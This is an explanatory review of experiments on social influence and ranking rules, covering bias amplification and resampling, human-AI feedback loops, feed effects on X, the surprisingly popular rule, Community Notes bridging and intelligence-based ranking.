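*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy directly in a much larger experiment. It collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions, ranging from identifying flags to guessing prices. Separate crowds saw either no other answers, the three most recent answers, three answers from the most confident people, or the current consensus. For multiple-choice questions, the consensus was the three most popular answers, in order.

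On these questions, the crowd's most popular answer was right 72% of the time when people saw no other answers, but only 67% of the time when they saw the consensus. Showing recent or confident answers made no significant difference. The first three people always answered on their own. If they happened to do badly, the other crowds recovered, but the crowd that saw the consensus did not, even though the display included the number of answers behind the consensus.

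The results for numerical questions are harder to interpret. Showing the median of the answers so far lowered the crowd's average rank from the 66th to the 63rd percentile, compared with people who answered alone. But the crowd's average error fell from 22% of the true value to 19%. Seeing the median may make the crowd slightly worse on a typical question but prevent a few very large mistakes. Whether that counts as harm depends on how much large mistakes matter.

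### How a group can become both more accurate and more biased

Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, gave participants a bias so that they could watch it spread, whereas people in the experiments above mostly brought their own knowledge and errors. Participants looked at 100 blue and green dots for one second, always split 51 to 49 or 52 to 48, and judged which colour had more. A correct answer earned 50 points. Some participants also earned a point for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. This bonus gave them no reason to answer dishonestly, but it did give them a reason to hope for that colour, and people's hopes tend to influence what they see.

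Experiment 1 had 2,400 participants in 40 networks. The networks differed in whether there was a bonus and whether participants saw other people's judgements, with ten networks for each combination. People took part in waves of eight. In the networks where participants saw others' judgements, each person learned how the eight people in the previous wave had judged the same display, for example that six of the eight had chosen green.

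Hardy and colleagues assigned green to half of each network and blue to the other half. If there was a bonus, a participant's assigned colour was the rewarded one. The researchers swapped the colours for one half, both in the displays and in the reported judgements, so everyone in a bonus network saw judgements that leaned towards their own rewarded colour, as if all their peers shared their bias. In a truly mixed network, the opposite biases would largely have cancelled out.

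| Condition | Correct | Chose assigned colour | Correct when assigned colour had more dots | Correct when other colour had more dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, alone | 60.4% | 52.6% | 63% | 58% |
| No bonus, saw others' judgements | 65.4% | 51.2% | 67% | 64% |
| Bonus, alone | 60.8% | 56.2% | 67% | 55% |
| Bonus, saw others' judgements | 64.6% | 61.8% | 76% | 53% |

The last two columns follow from the other figures, because the assigned colour had more dots in exactly half of the displays. They show how accuracy and bias can rise together. Among people with a bonus, seeing others' judgements raised accuracy from 67% to 76% when the rewarded colour was the right answer, and lowered it from 55% to 53% when it was the wrong one. Because the gain was larger than the loss, overall accuracy rose even as people chose their rewarded colour more often. A platform that tracked only average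 accuracy would not detect that people had become slightly worse at recognising an unwelcome answer.

Hardy and colleagues explained this with a model in which people treat earlier judgements as independent evidence:

log-odds of choosing green = α(k − n/2) + γ + β

In the formula, k of the n earlier participants chose green, and α is the weight that people give to those participants' judgements. γ is the evidence in the display, and β is the person's bias towards green. Evidence and bias enter the formula in the same way, and both affect the judgements that the next wave sees, so passing judgements on strengthens the effects of both.

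If the dots were evenly split and everyone had the average bias that Hardy and colleagues estimated for people working alone, about 57% of the first wave would choose their rewarded colour. With the estimated α of 0.232, that share would rise to about 60% in the second wave and level off near 62%.

People still gave other people's judgements too little weight. An α of 0.232 would be right if each earlier judgement were only 53% accurate, but people working alone were right about 61% of the time. If the eight earlier judgements were independent and all the displays equally hard, a person without a bonus who followed the majority of those eight judgements and their own would be right about 74% of the time, whereas participants were right 65% of the time. So people can fail to allow for a shared bias and still leave much of the available evidence unused. In the model, trusting others more would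 increase both accuracy and the bias.

### Showing people a more representative sample

Hardy and colleagues then tested a way to reduce the bias without hiding other people's judgements. Their *resampling* rule gives each judgement a weight:

weight = probability that a typical member of the target population would make this judgement / probability that this person would make it

The system then randomly samples a new set of judgements in proportion to these weights. A judgement that goes against a person's usual bias gets more weight because it is more surprising.

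Suppose eight people biased towards green each have a 70% chance of choosing green for a particular display, while an unbiased person would have a 50% chance. Six choose green and two choose blue. Each green judgement gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each blue one gets 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. Green judgements then have 56% of the total weight, so the next person sees about 4.5 green judgements out of eight on average, instead of six. If all eight choose green, which happens about 6% of the time, the rule cannot correct the bias because there are no blue judgements to show.

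The system had no data on the right answers or on which colour each person was paid for. It used each person's own judgements to estimate their bias, and everyone's judgements to estimate how green each display looked.

In Experiment 2, 2,464 people took part in networks where everyone had the same rewarded colour, so there was no need to swap colours. People chose their rewarded colour 54.0% of the time alone, 56.7% when they saw ordinary judgements from their network, and 54.5% when they saw resampled ones. Accuracy was 57.4% alone, 63.0% with ordinary judgements and 62.1% with resampled ones, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Resampling therefore removed about four fifths of the added bias and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

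Experiment 3 had 960 participants and imitated a platform where the most biased people share the most. The more biased a person was, the more often the next wave saw their judgements. People chose their rewarded colour 52.7% of the time alone, 57.6% after seeing this skewed sample and 54.0% after resampling. Accuracy was about the same with or without resampling (59.9% and 59.4%). The experiment had only two waves, so it did not test whether the benefit lasts. Resampling also reduced bias in simulations of larger networks with a few very influential members.

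The resampling rule brings each network closer to the target population, which is not always closer to the truth. These experiments paid equal numbers of people for each colour, so the population as a whole had no bias. If most people on a platform were mistaken in the same direction and the rule used their average as its target, it would preserve the mistake and could spread it to a small community with better evidence. If someone kept endorsing an unpopular claim because they knew more, the system would treat them as biased and give their endorsements less weight. Resampling is therefore a promising remedy for a bubble inside a balanced population, but it could amplify a majority belief elsewhere.

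### When an AI learns the bias

Glickman and Sharot studied a similar loop that included an AI in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, which was slightly too often. A neural network trained on their judgements chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the network's answers became more likely to choose "sad". Interacting with other people amplified the bias much less.

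A classifier can exaggerate a slight tendency when the evidence is weak. If it learned that 53% of ambiguous sets were labelled "sad" and always gave the more common label, it would label them all "sad". Acemoglu and colleagues' averaging model does not account for this. In another task, though, people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate.

This is direct evidence that people can pick up a bias that an AI has learned from other people and strengthened. But the study followed the bias from people to the AI and back only once. It did not test what would happen if developers repeatedly retrained an AI on the judgements it had influenced.

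### Rank and attention

Most platforms also influence people through the order in which they show things. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts. Each screenshot had ten posts, and participants chose one to three they wanted to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions, which separated the effect of rank from that of content.

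The odds that someone would choose a post fell by about 40% when it was moved from the top to one of the last five places. A post with a 20% chance of being chosen at the top would have about a 13% chance in one of those places. Yet people did not rate higher-ranked posts as significantly more relevant, trustworthy or well made, and few said that rank had affected their choices. Showing the numbers of votes and comments in the screenshots also made no significant difference. All the posts had already reached a list of popular posts, so people may have learned little from the counts about which were better.

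Popularity labels can strengthen the effect of position. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose the better of two randomly ordered answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. People chose the first answer 52% of the time when they knew nothing about the order, and 59% of the time when that answer was labeled as the most popular.

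Burghardt and colleagues estimated that, with the label, 8% of choices were random guesses and 21% of the remaining choices went to the first answer regardless of quality. Suppose 60% of people who judge the answers on their merits prefer the better one. It will then get about 67% of votes when it is first but only 48% when it is second. If the worse answer takes an early lead, it will therefore tend to keep it. In general, a popularity ranking is certain to put the better answer first in the long run only if the share of such people who prefer it is above

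1 / (2(1 − p))

where p is the share of non-random choices that go to the first answer regardless of quality. At p = 0.21, the threshold is about 63%. If p is one half or more, no difference in quality is large enough. These long-run results come from simulations and calculations based on the experiment, in which people made separate choices and did not build up a ranking together.

### X's feed and political attitudes

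*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feed changes what people think over time. The researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They paid participants to keep to their assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

The algorithmic feed favoured engaging posts. Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also showed somewhat more conservative content and less than half as many posts from news organisations.

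Among people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the algorithmic feed made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Party loyalty and hostility between supporters of different parties did not change significantly.

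Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on these views, likely because people still saw posts from accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that some people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from those who used the algorithmic one in ways that the surveys did not capture.

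This is strong evidence that a real feed can change political attitudes. The study did not test people's knowledge of facts, and priorities such as reducing crime or immigration have no correct answer, so the results do not show whether the feed made people more or less accurate. The feed also changed the topics, sources and popularity of posts at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of favouring popular posts.

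### Which assumptions of the models have support

There is good evidence that people pay more attention to high-ranked items. Chan and colleagues' results also fit the more specific assumption in Germano and Sobbrio's model that users click on high-ranked sites without treating rank as evidence of quality. The evidence is also good that early chance events can have lasting effects, both on tastes in the music market and on accuracy in Simoiu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The dot experiments and the experiments on correlation neglect support the idea of a naive user who does not allow for shared bias.

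Other assumptions look too simple. Xie and colleagues' model of ratings assumes that people imitate high and low ratings equally, but users of the news site often corrected undeserved down-votes and rarely corrected undeserved up-votes. The models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Dasaratha and He also leave out that a feed can change whom people follow. If the effect on X is typical, the influence that popular posts had already had might not fade quickly after a platform stopped favouring them.

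None of these experiments tested the models' main thresholds. To look for a critical virality weight, researchers would have to run many separate populations at different weights, give each user new evidence, and record which stories users shared and whether they learned the truth. The next section describes an experiment that compares five feed rules. Testing Acemoglu and colleagues' result on updating speed would require communities that rely on an AI to different degrees, with some AIs retrained quickly and others slowly. To test for lock-in, researchers would have to measure people's certainty over many rounds while an AI repeated their own beliefs back to them and new evidence kept arriving.

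## Ranking and polling rules meant to keep minority information

Platforms can protect minority information by resampling the judgements they show, delaying popularity weighting, giving a minority more weight in an AI's training data, using local aggregators, or sending some users to untried options. Three other rules change what counts as support for an answer or a post. The surprisingly popular rule compares people's votes with their forecasts of the vote. Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and intelligence-based ranking shows people posts that their own side often overlooks.

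### Asking people to forecast the vote

Majority support can be evidence against a claim if a true claim would have attracted even more of it. A platform seldom knows how much support to expect, but its users may have some idea. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking them. Their *surprisingly popular rule* has three steps:

1. Ask each person for their answer.
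2. Ask each person what percentage of the others will give each answer.
3. Choose the answer that gets more votes than people forecast on average.

Suppose 65% of readers say that zinc lozenges shorten colds, but the average forecast was that 75% would say so. "No" then has 35% of the vote, more than the 25% forecast, so the rule chooses "no".

To see why this might be right, suppose 86% of readers would say yes if the lozenges worked. If they didn't work, 65% would still say yes, because many colds end quickly anyway. Readers know both figures and start out 50% confident that the lozenges work. A reader whose own experience favours the lozenges becomes 57% confident, and so expects 0.57 × 86% + 0.43 × 65%, or 77%, of the others to say yes. A reader with the opposite experience becomes 29% confident and expects 71% to say yes.

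If the lozenges do not work, 65% of respondents answer yes, and the average forecast of that share is 75%. If they do work, 86% answer yes, and the average forecast is 76%. The right answer is more common than forecast in both cases, whereas the majority answers yes whether or not the lozenges work.

The general proof uses the same idea. An answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong, and every forecast of its vote lies between those two totals. On average, people therefore underestimate the vote for the right answer.

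This guarantee applies to questions with two possible answers and a very large crowd in which some people vote for the wrong answer. People's signals must be independent once the truth is fixed. Everyone must update by Bayes' rule from the same prior, know how common each signal would be under each answer, and need the same level of confidence to vote yes. The rule can still work when people depart from some of these conditions. Suppose readers in the zinc example simply forecast the result they would expect if their own answer were right. The average forecast is then 79%, and "no" still wins. But the rule can only find the answer that the crowd's evidence best supports, which may be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

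Asking people how confident they are would not be enough to identify the right answer. Prelec and colleagues gave an example of two questions on which two thirds of people say yes. On both, people who say yes are 67% confident and people who say no are 83% confident. Yet the right answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. On the first, 95% would have said yes if "yes" were right, well above the two thirds who did. On the second, only 17% would have said yes if "no" were right, well below the two thirds who did.

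### Tests on facts and prices

Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 items, including trivia, skin lesions that dermatologists diagnosed from photographs, and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on questions about US state capitals. Most people wrongly say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know it is Harrisburg also expect to be outnumbered. The improvement on trivia was only 14%, because people's forecasts of others' answers were mostly close to an even split, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority.

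Voting can count common knowledge many times over, as it did with the artworks. Most art is cheap, so a gallery manager has good reason to guess a low price for an unfamiliar work. When twenty professionals vote, each vote reflects this same knowledge. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the panel's majority vote had only a 10% chance of being right. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias, in effect by accepting a high price once about 25% of the panel voted for it.

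### When the minority knows no better

The "surprisingly popular" rule needs a minority that has better evidence and knows it is a minority. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule on future events, where such people may be scarce. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
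|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| The same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did best among people who had shown that they knew the subject, but its lead was small. In basketball, the lead was six and a half games out of 465, counting a tie as half a correct prediction. Among people who only called themselves experts on politics, the rule did clearly worse than a majority vote. FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts beat the rule in all three sets of events.

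Questions with more than two answers cause another problem, because several answers can be more popular than people predicted. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) therefore ask people for the probability of each answer and for a forecast of the crowd's average probabilities. Their method compares people's forecasts with their own beliefs to estimate what the crowd would believe on average if each answer were true, then chooses the answer whose estimate is closest to the crowd's actual average.

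In their experiment, 199 participants judged the prices of 20 digital artworks. The new method placed 12 in the correct half of the price range, and a version of the surprisingly popular rule placed 10, no better than chance. The difference was not statistically significant. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) presents another method that uses forecasts of other people's forecasts. This method has stronger support, because it beat existing approaches on 500 yes-or-no problems.

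Shared sources are probably a bigger obstacle on a platform. Chen and colleagues allow people's signals to be somewhat related, but warn that even their method would not suit people who all rely on the same few news sources. If a false report that zinc is useless convinces 30% of readers, and people expect only 20% to say "no", the surprisingly popular rule will choose "no" only because the report spread further than people realised.

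People also need to make their forecasts before they see a count. Once a platform shows that 65% of readers have said yes, most people will forecast 65%, and comparing the forecasts with the votes will reveal nothing.

Dishonest forecasts can change the result too. In the zinc example, "yes" would win if 13% of readers, all of them yes-voters, forecast that nobody would say yes. Prelec and colleagues suggested discouraging this with the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring system that rewards people for accurate forecasts and for giving answers that prove more common than predicted. In theory, people score highest by being honest, but a small reward may not deter somebody with a political goal.

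### How Community Notes finds agreement between opponents

*Bridging-based ranking* needs a record of how the same people have rated many items, but it needs no forecasts. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a system on X in which users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. X published notes by majority rule until it switched to bridging on 28 February 2022. Meta has modelled its own programme on X's.

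The system fits a formula to all the ratings at once, with "not helpful" counting as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. For person u and note n,

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how much more or less generous this person is than others. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the person's and the note's positions on a line. The system gives similar positions to people who rate notes alike. It isn't told who is left-wing or right-wing, but in practice the line largely matches left and right. The product fᵤ × fₙ is positive when person and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The *note intercept*, iₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain. In the core version described in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), X publishes a note if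 its intercept is at least 0.4.

This technique is called *matrix factorization* because it approximates a huge table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each note. The system picks the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the penalty is five times heavier on intercepts than on positions. The system therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, and a note needs support from both sides to get a high intercept.

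Suppose 80 raters are at position +1 and 20 are at −1. All of them are equally generous, μ is 0.2, and we ignore the penalty.

| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, all raters | Note's position | Note intercept | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

Note A has more support overall, but only Note B reaches the threshold. In this example, a note's intercept depends on the unweighted average of the two camps' approval rates, so one member of the smaller camp has as much influence as four members of the larger.

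This protects the smaller camp from being outvoted, but it also makes accounts in that camp more useful to an attacker. With the other values unchanged, six extra accounts in the smaller camp could get Note A published by rating it helpful, and nine could block Note B. Andreou and Sirivianos cite 2025 simulations by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists defences that X has added, including software that detects groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period to collect more ratings on provisionally helpful notes.

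### Accuracy, speed and coverage

*Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, cites early research in which notes that raters found helpful also tended to be accurate, at least in some domains.

Collecting ratings from both sides takes time, and late notes do little to reduce reposts. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours.

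Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 213 million ratings and found that X had published only about 11% of notes. Many of the others may have deserved to stay hidden, so this figure does not show how much good information the system loses. But the system's design probably causes some of the gaps in coverage. X's model measures disagreement along only one dimension, and Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, which they interpret as trust in institutions. The model may give almost the same position to two conservatives who disagree about whether to believe health agencies, so their agreement on a vaccine note does not count as bridging a divide.

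Among notes with many ratings and little political disagreement, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least along the second line of disagreement and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and leave open whether X should publish more of them.

Small languages are mainly short of raters. X published 7.8% of Greek notes, and would have published 11.7% if they had received as many ratings as notes elsewhere.

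A separate policy may discourage the dissent that bridging is meant to protect. In September 2022, X began scoring raters on whether they agreed with each note's final status, and new contributors now need a minimum score before they can write notes. Raters who expect to be outvoted have a reason to follow the majority, so their ratings carry less information about what they know, much as in an information cascade. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after the change, the minority camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and controversial posts attracted fewer notes than other posts.

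Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. The correlation between people's ratings and how well the notes matched their politics fell from 0.79 to 0.53. They interpret this as strategic conformity, but the correlation would also fall if people had started to judge notes on their merits. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which compares the months before and after X's switch to bridging, attributes a decline in polarization to that switch. Ratings alone cannot show whether dissenters dropped a bias or withheld evidence.

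Alimohammadi and colleagues instead propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their method predicted new ratings better than X's did, but it has not yet been shown to select more accurate notes.

### When cross-group approval is a sign of truth

Approval from two camps is good evidence that a note is accurate if the camps make different mistakes. Suppose half of all notes are accurate, and each camp approves 80% of the accurate notes and 40% of the inaccurate ones. If the camps' mistakes are independent, a note approved by both has an 80% chance of being accurate. If both camps always follow the same source, the second approval adds no information, and the chance is 67%. Bridging works best when the camps' biases are opposed, because a falsehood that pleases one camp will usually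 annoy the other.

A note that splits the camps may still be true. Note A, approved by 90% of one camp and 10% of the other, could be a partisan falsehood or a fact that embarrasses one camp. The ratings are the same either way, so bridging withholds the note in both cases. That caution makes sense for labels on other people's posts, where a false correction can do more harm than no correction. It is harder to defend in a news feed, which would leave out well-supported facts whenever one side disliked them.

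Bridging also doesn't help a well-informed minority scattered across both camps. If only the best-informed 20% of each camp recognise that a note is right, the note gets 20% approval in each camp and stays hidden.

### Showing people what their own side overlooks

*Intelligence-based ranking* aims at accuracy instead of agreement. It promotes posts that are likely to change people's beliefs in a way that makes the group more accurate as a whole. When people state their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, the group's error is

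collective error = (T − average belief)²

where T is 100 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A post that lowers the average belief from 60 to 55 reduces the error from 3,600 to 3,025 if the claim is false, but increases it from 1,600 to 2,025 if the claim is true. Nobody can calculate a post's benefit without knowing the answer, so a working system has to estimate it from something else.

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, ranked posts using votes and users' political leanings. For a liberal reader, a post's score was the number of conservatives who had upvoted it plus the number of liberals who had passed over it without voting. A post with 60 conservative upvotes and 50 liberal passes would outrank one with 80 conservative upvotes and 10 liberal passes. For a conservative reader, the scoring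 was reversed. The researchers hoped that high-scoring posts would contain "inconvenient facts" that one side valued and the other had neglected.

The score does not measure accuracy, though. Researchers can test accuracy only on questions whose answers eventually become known, and success on those questions does not guarantee success on others.

### An experiment with five feeds

Burton and colleagues compared this rule with four others in an experiment with about 1,500 US residents. They published a new version of the study in 2026, but the figures below come from their 2024 conference paper.

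In the first stage, 497 people upvoted, downvoted or passed on 72 short posts, twelve on each of six topics. Half of the posts on each topic argued for a claim and half against it. Three of the claims were forecasts that the S&P 500 share index would be lower at the end of July 2023 than at the end of January, that July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, and that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of that month. Only the heat forecast came true. The other three claims were opinions about content moderation, gender-neutral bathrooms and religion. People upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with them and 24% of those that did not.

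In the second stage, 995 new people stated their belief on each topic, read a feed of three posts and stated their belief again. Each person saw feeds built by one of five rules:

- **Random:** any three posts on the topic.
- **Engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined.
- **Personalized engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's political side.
- **Bridging:** the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
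- **Intelligence-based:** the posts with the highest scores under the rule described above.

Burton and colleagues predicted that bridging would bring opinions together the most, and that intelligence-based ranking would most improve both the group's average forecast and individuals' forecasts. They drew thousands of groups of 100 people from each condition and counted how often one rule's groups improved more than another's. In the table, a figure above 50% means that groups under the rule in the column heading improved more in most comparisons.

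| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: accuracy of the group's average | Intelligence-based: accuracy of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | | |

All three predictions were only partly right. Bridging produced more consensus than personalized engagement ranking but less than every other rule, including random selection. Intelligence-based ranking produced higher accuracy than three other rules but much lower accuracy than ordinary engagement ranking. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports better accuracy for intelligence-based ranking than for "engagement-based ranking", but this is true only for the personalized version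 of engagement ranking.

How much readers liked a feed was a poor guide to how well it informed them. The personalized engagement feed did worst on consensus and on both measures of accuracy, yet readers gave its posts the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful. They found the posts in the ordinary engagement feed the least civil and the most emotional.

Bridging may have performed weakly because the experiment ranked posts only by how evenly their upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives. Under that rule, a post with five upvotes from each side would outrank one with 150 liberal and 120 conservative upvotes. Community Notes requires high approval as well as balance.

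Intelligence-based ranking outperformed random selection by more for individuals than for the group's average. Convergence may explain some of this difference, since individuals become more accurate on average when their beliefs move closer together, even if the group's average stays the same.

Three forecasts are too few to show which rule is generally more accurate, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* stresses that the effects varied by topic. Each rule also had only about 200 readers, and all its groups of 100 came from them, so the percentages do not show how much the results would change with different people. The standard for success was also lenient, since Burton and colleagues counted any average above 51% as a win.

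Northwestern University (2026) reports that, in a study on Bluesky around the 2024 US presidential election, engagement-based feeds increased moral outrage and left users less able to judge social norms. Chronological feeds, and feeds that varied how extreme the posts were, showed people less contentious content.

### Choosing between the rules

| Rule | Information needed | Likely form of manipulation | Amplification addressed |
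|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | An answer and a forecast from each person, before they see a count | Dishonest forecasts | Excess influence of widely shared knowledge |
| Bridging | Many ratings by the same people, from both camps | Accounts that pose as members of the other camp | Excess influence and exposure of the larger camp |
| Intelligence-based | Votes and political leanings, plus known outcomes for testing | Coordinated upvotes from the other camp | Excess exposure to one's own side's views |

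None of these rules corrects overconfidence. The surprisingly popular rule selects an answer without giving its probability, and the other two only affect what people see. A naive user could still take a published note as proof, or count three posts that repeat one source as three separate signals.

The best choice depends on where the missing evidence is. When a few well-informed people are scattered across the population, as in the question about Pennsylvania's capital, the surprisingly popular rule can identify them, but bridging can't. When one political camp holds most of the evidence, intelligence-based ranking may spread it to the other camp, while bridging would hold it back. But if that camp is repeating a falsehood, bridging offers the best protection, and intelligence-based ranking could spread it to people who had ignored it.
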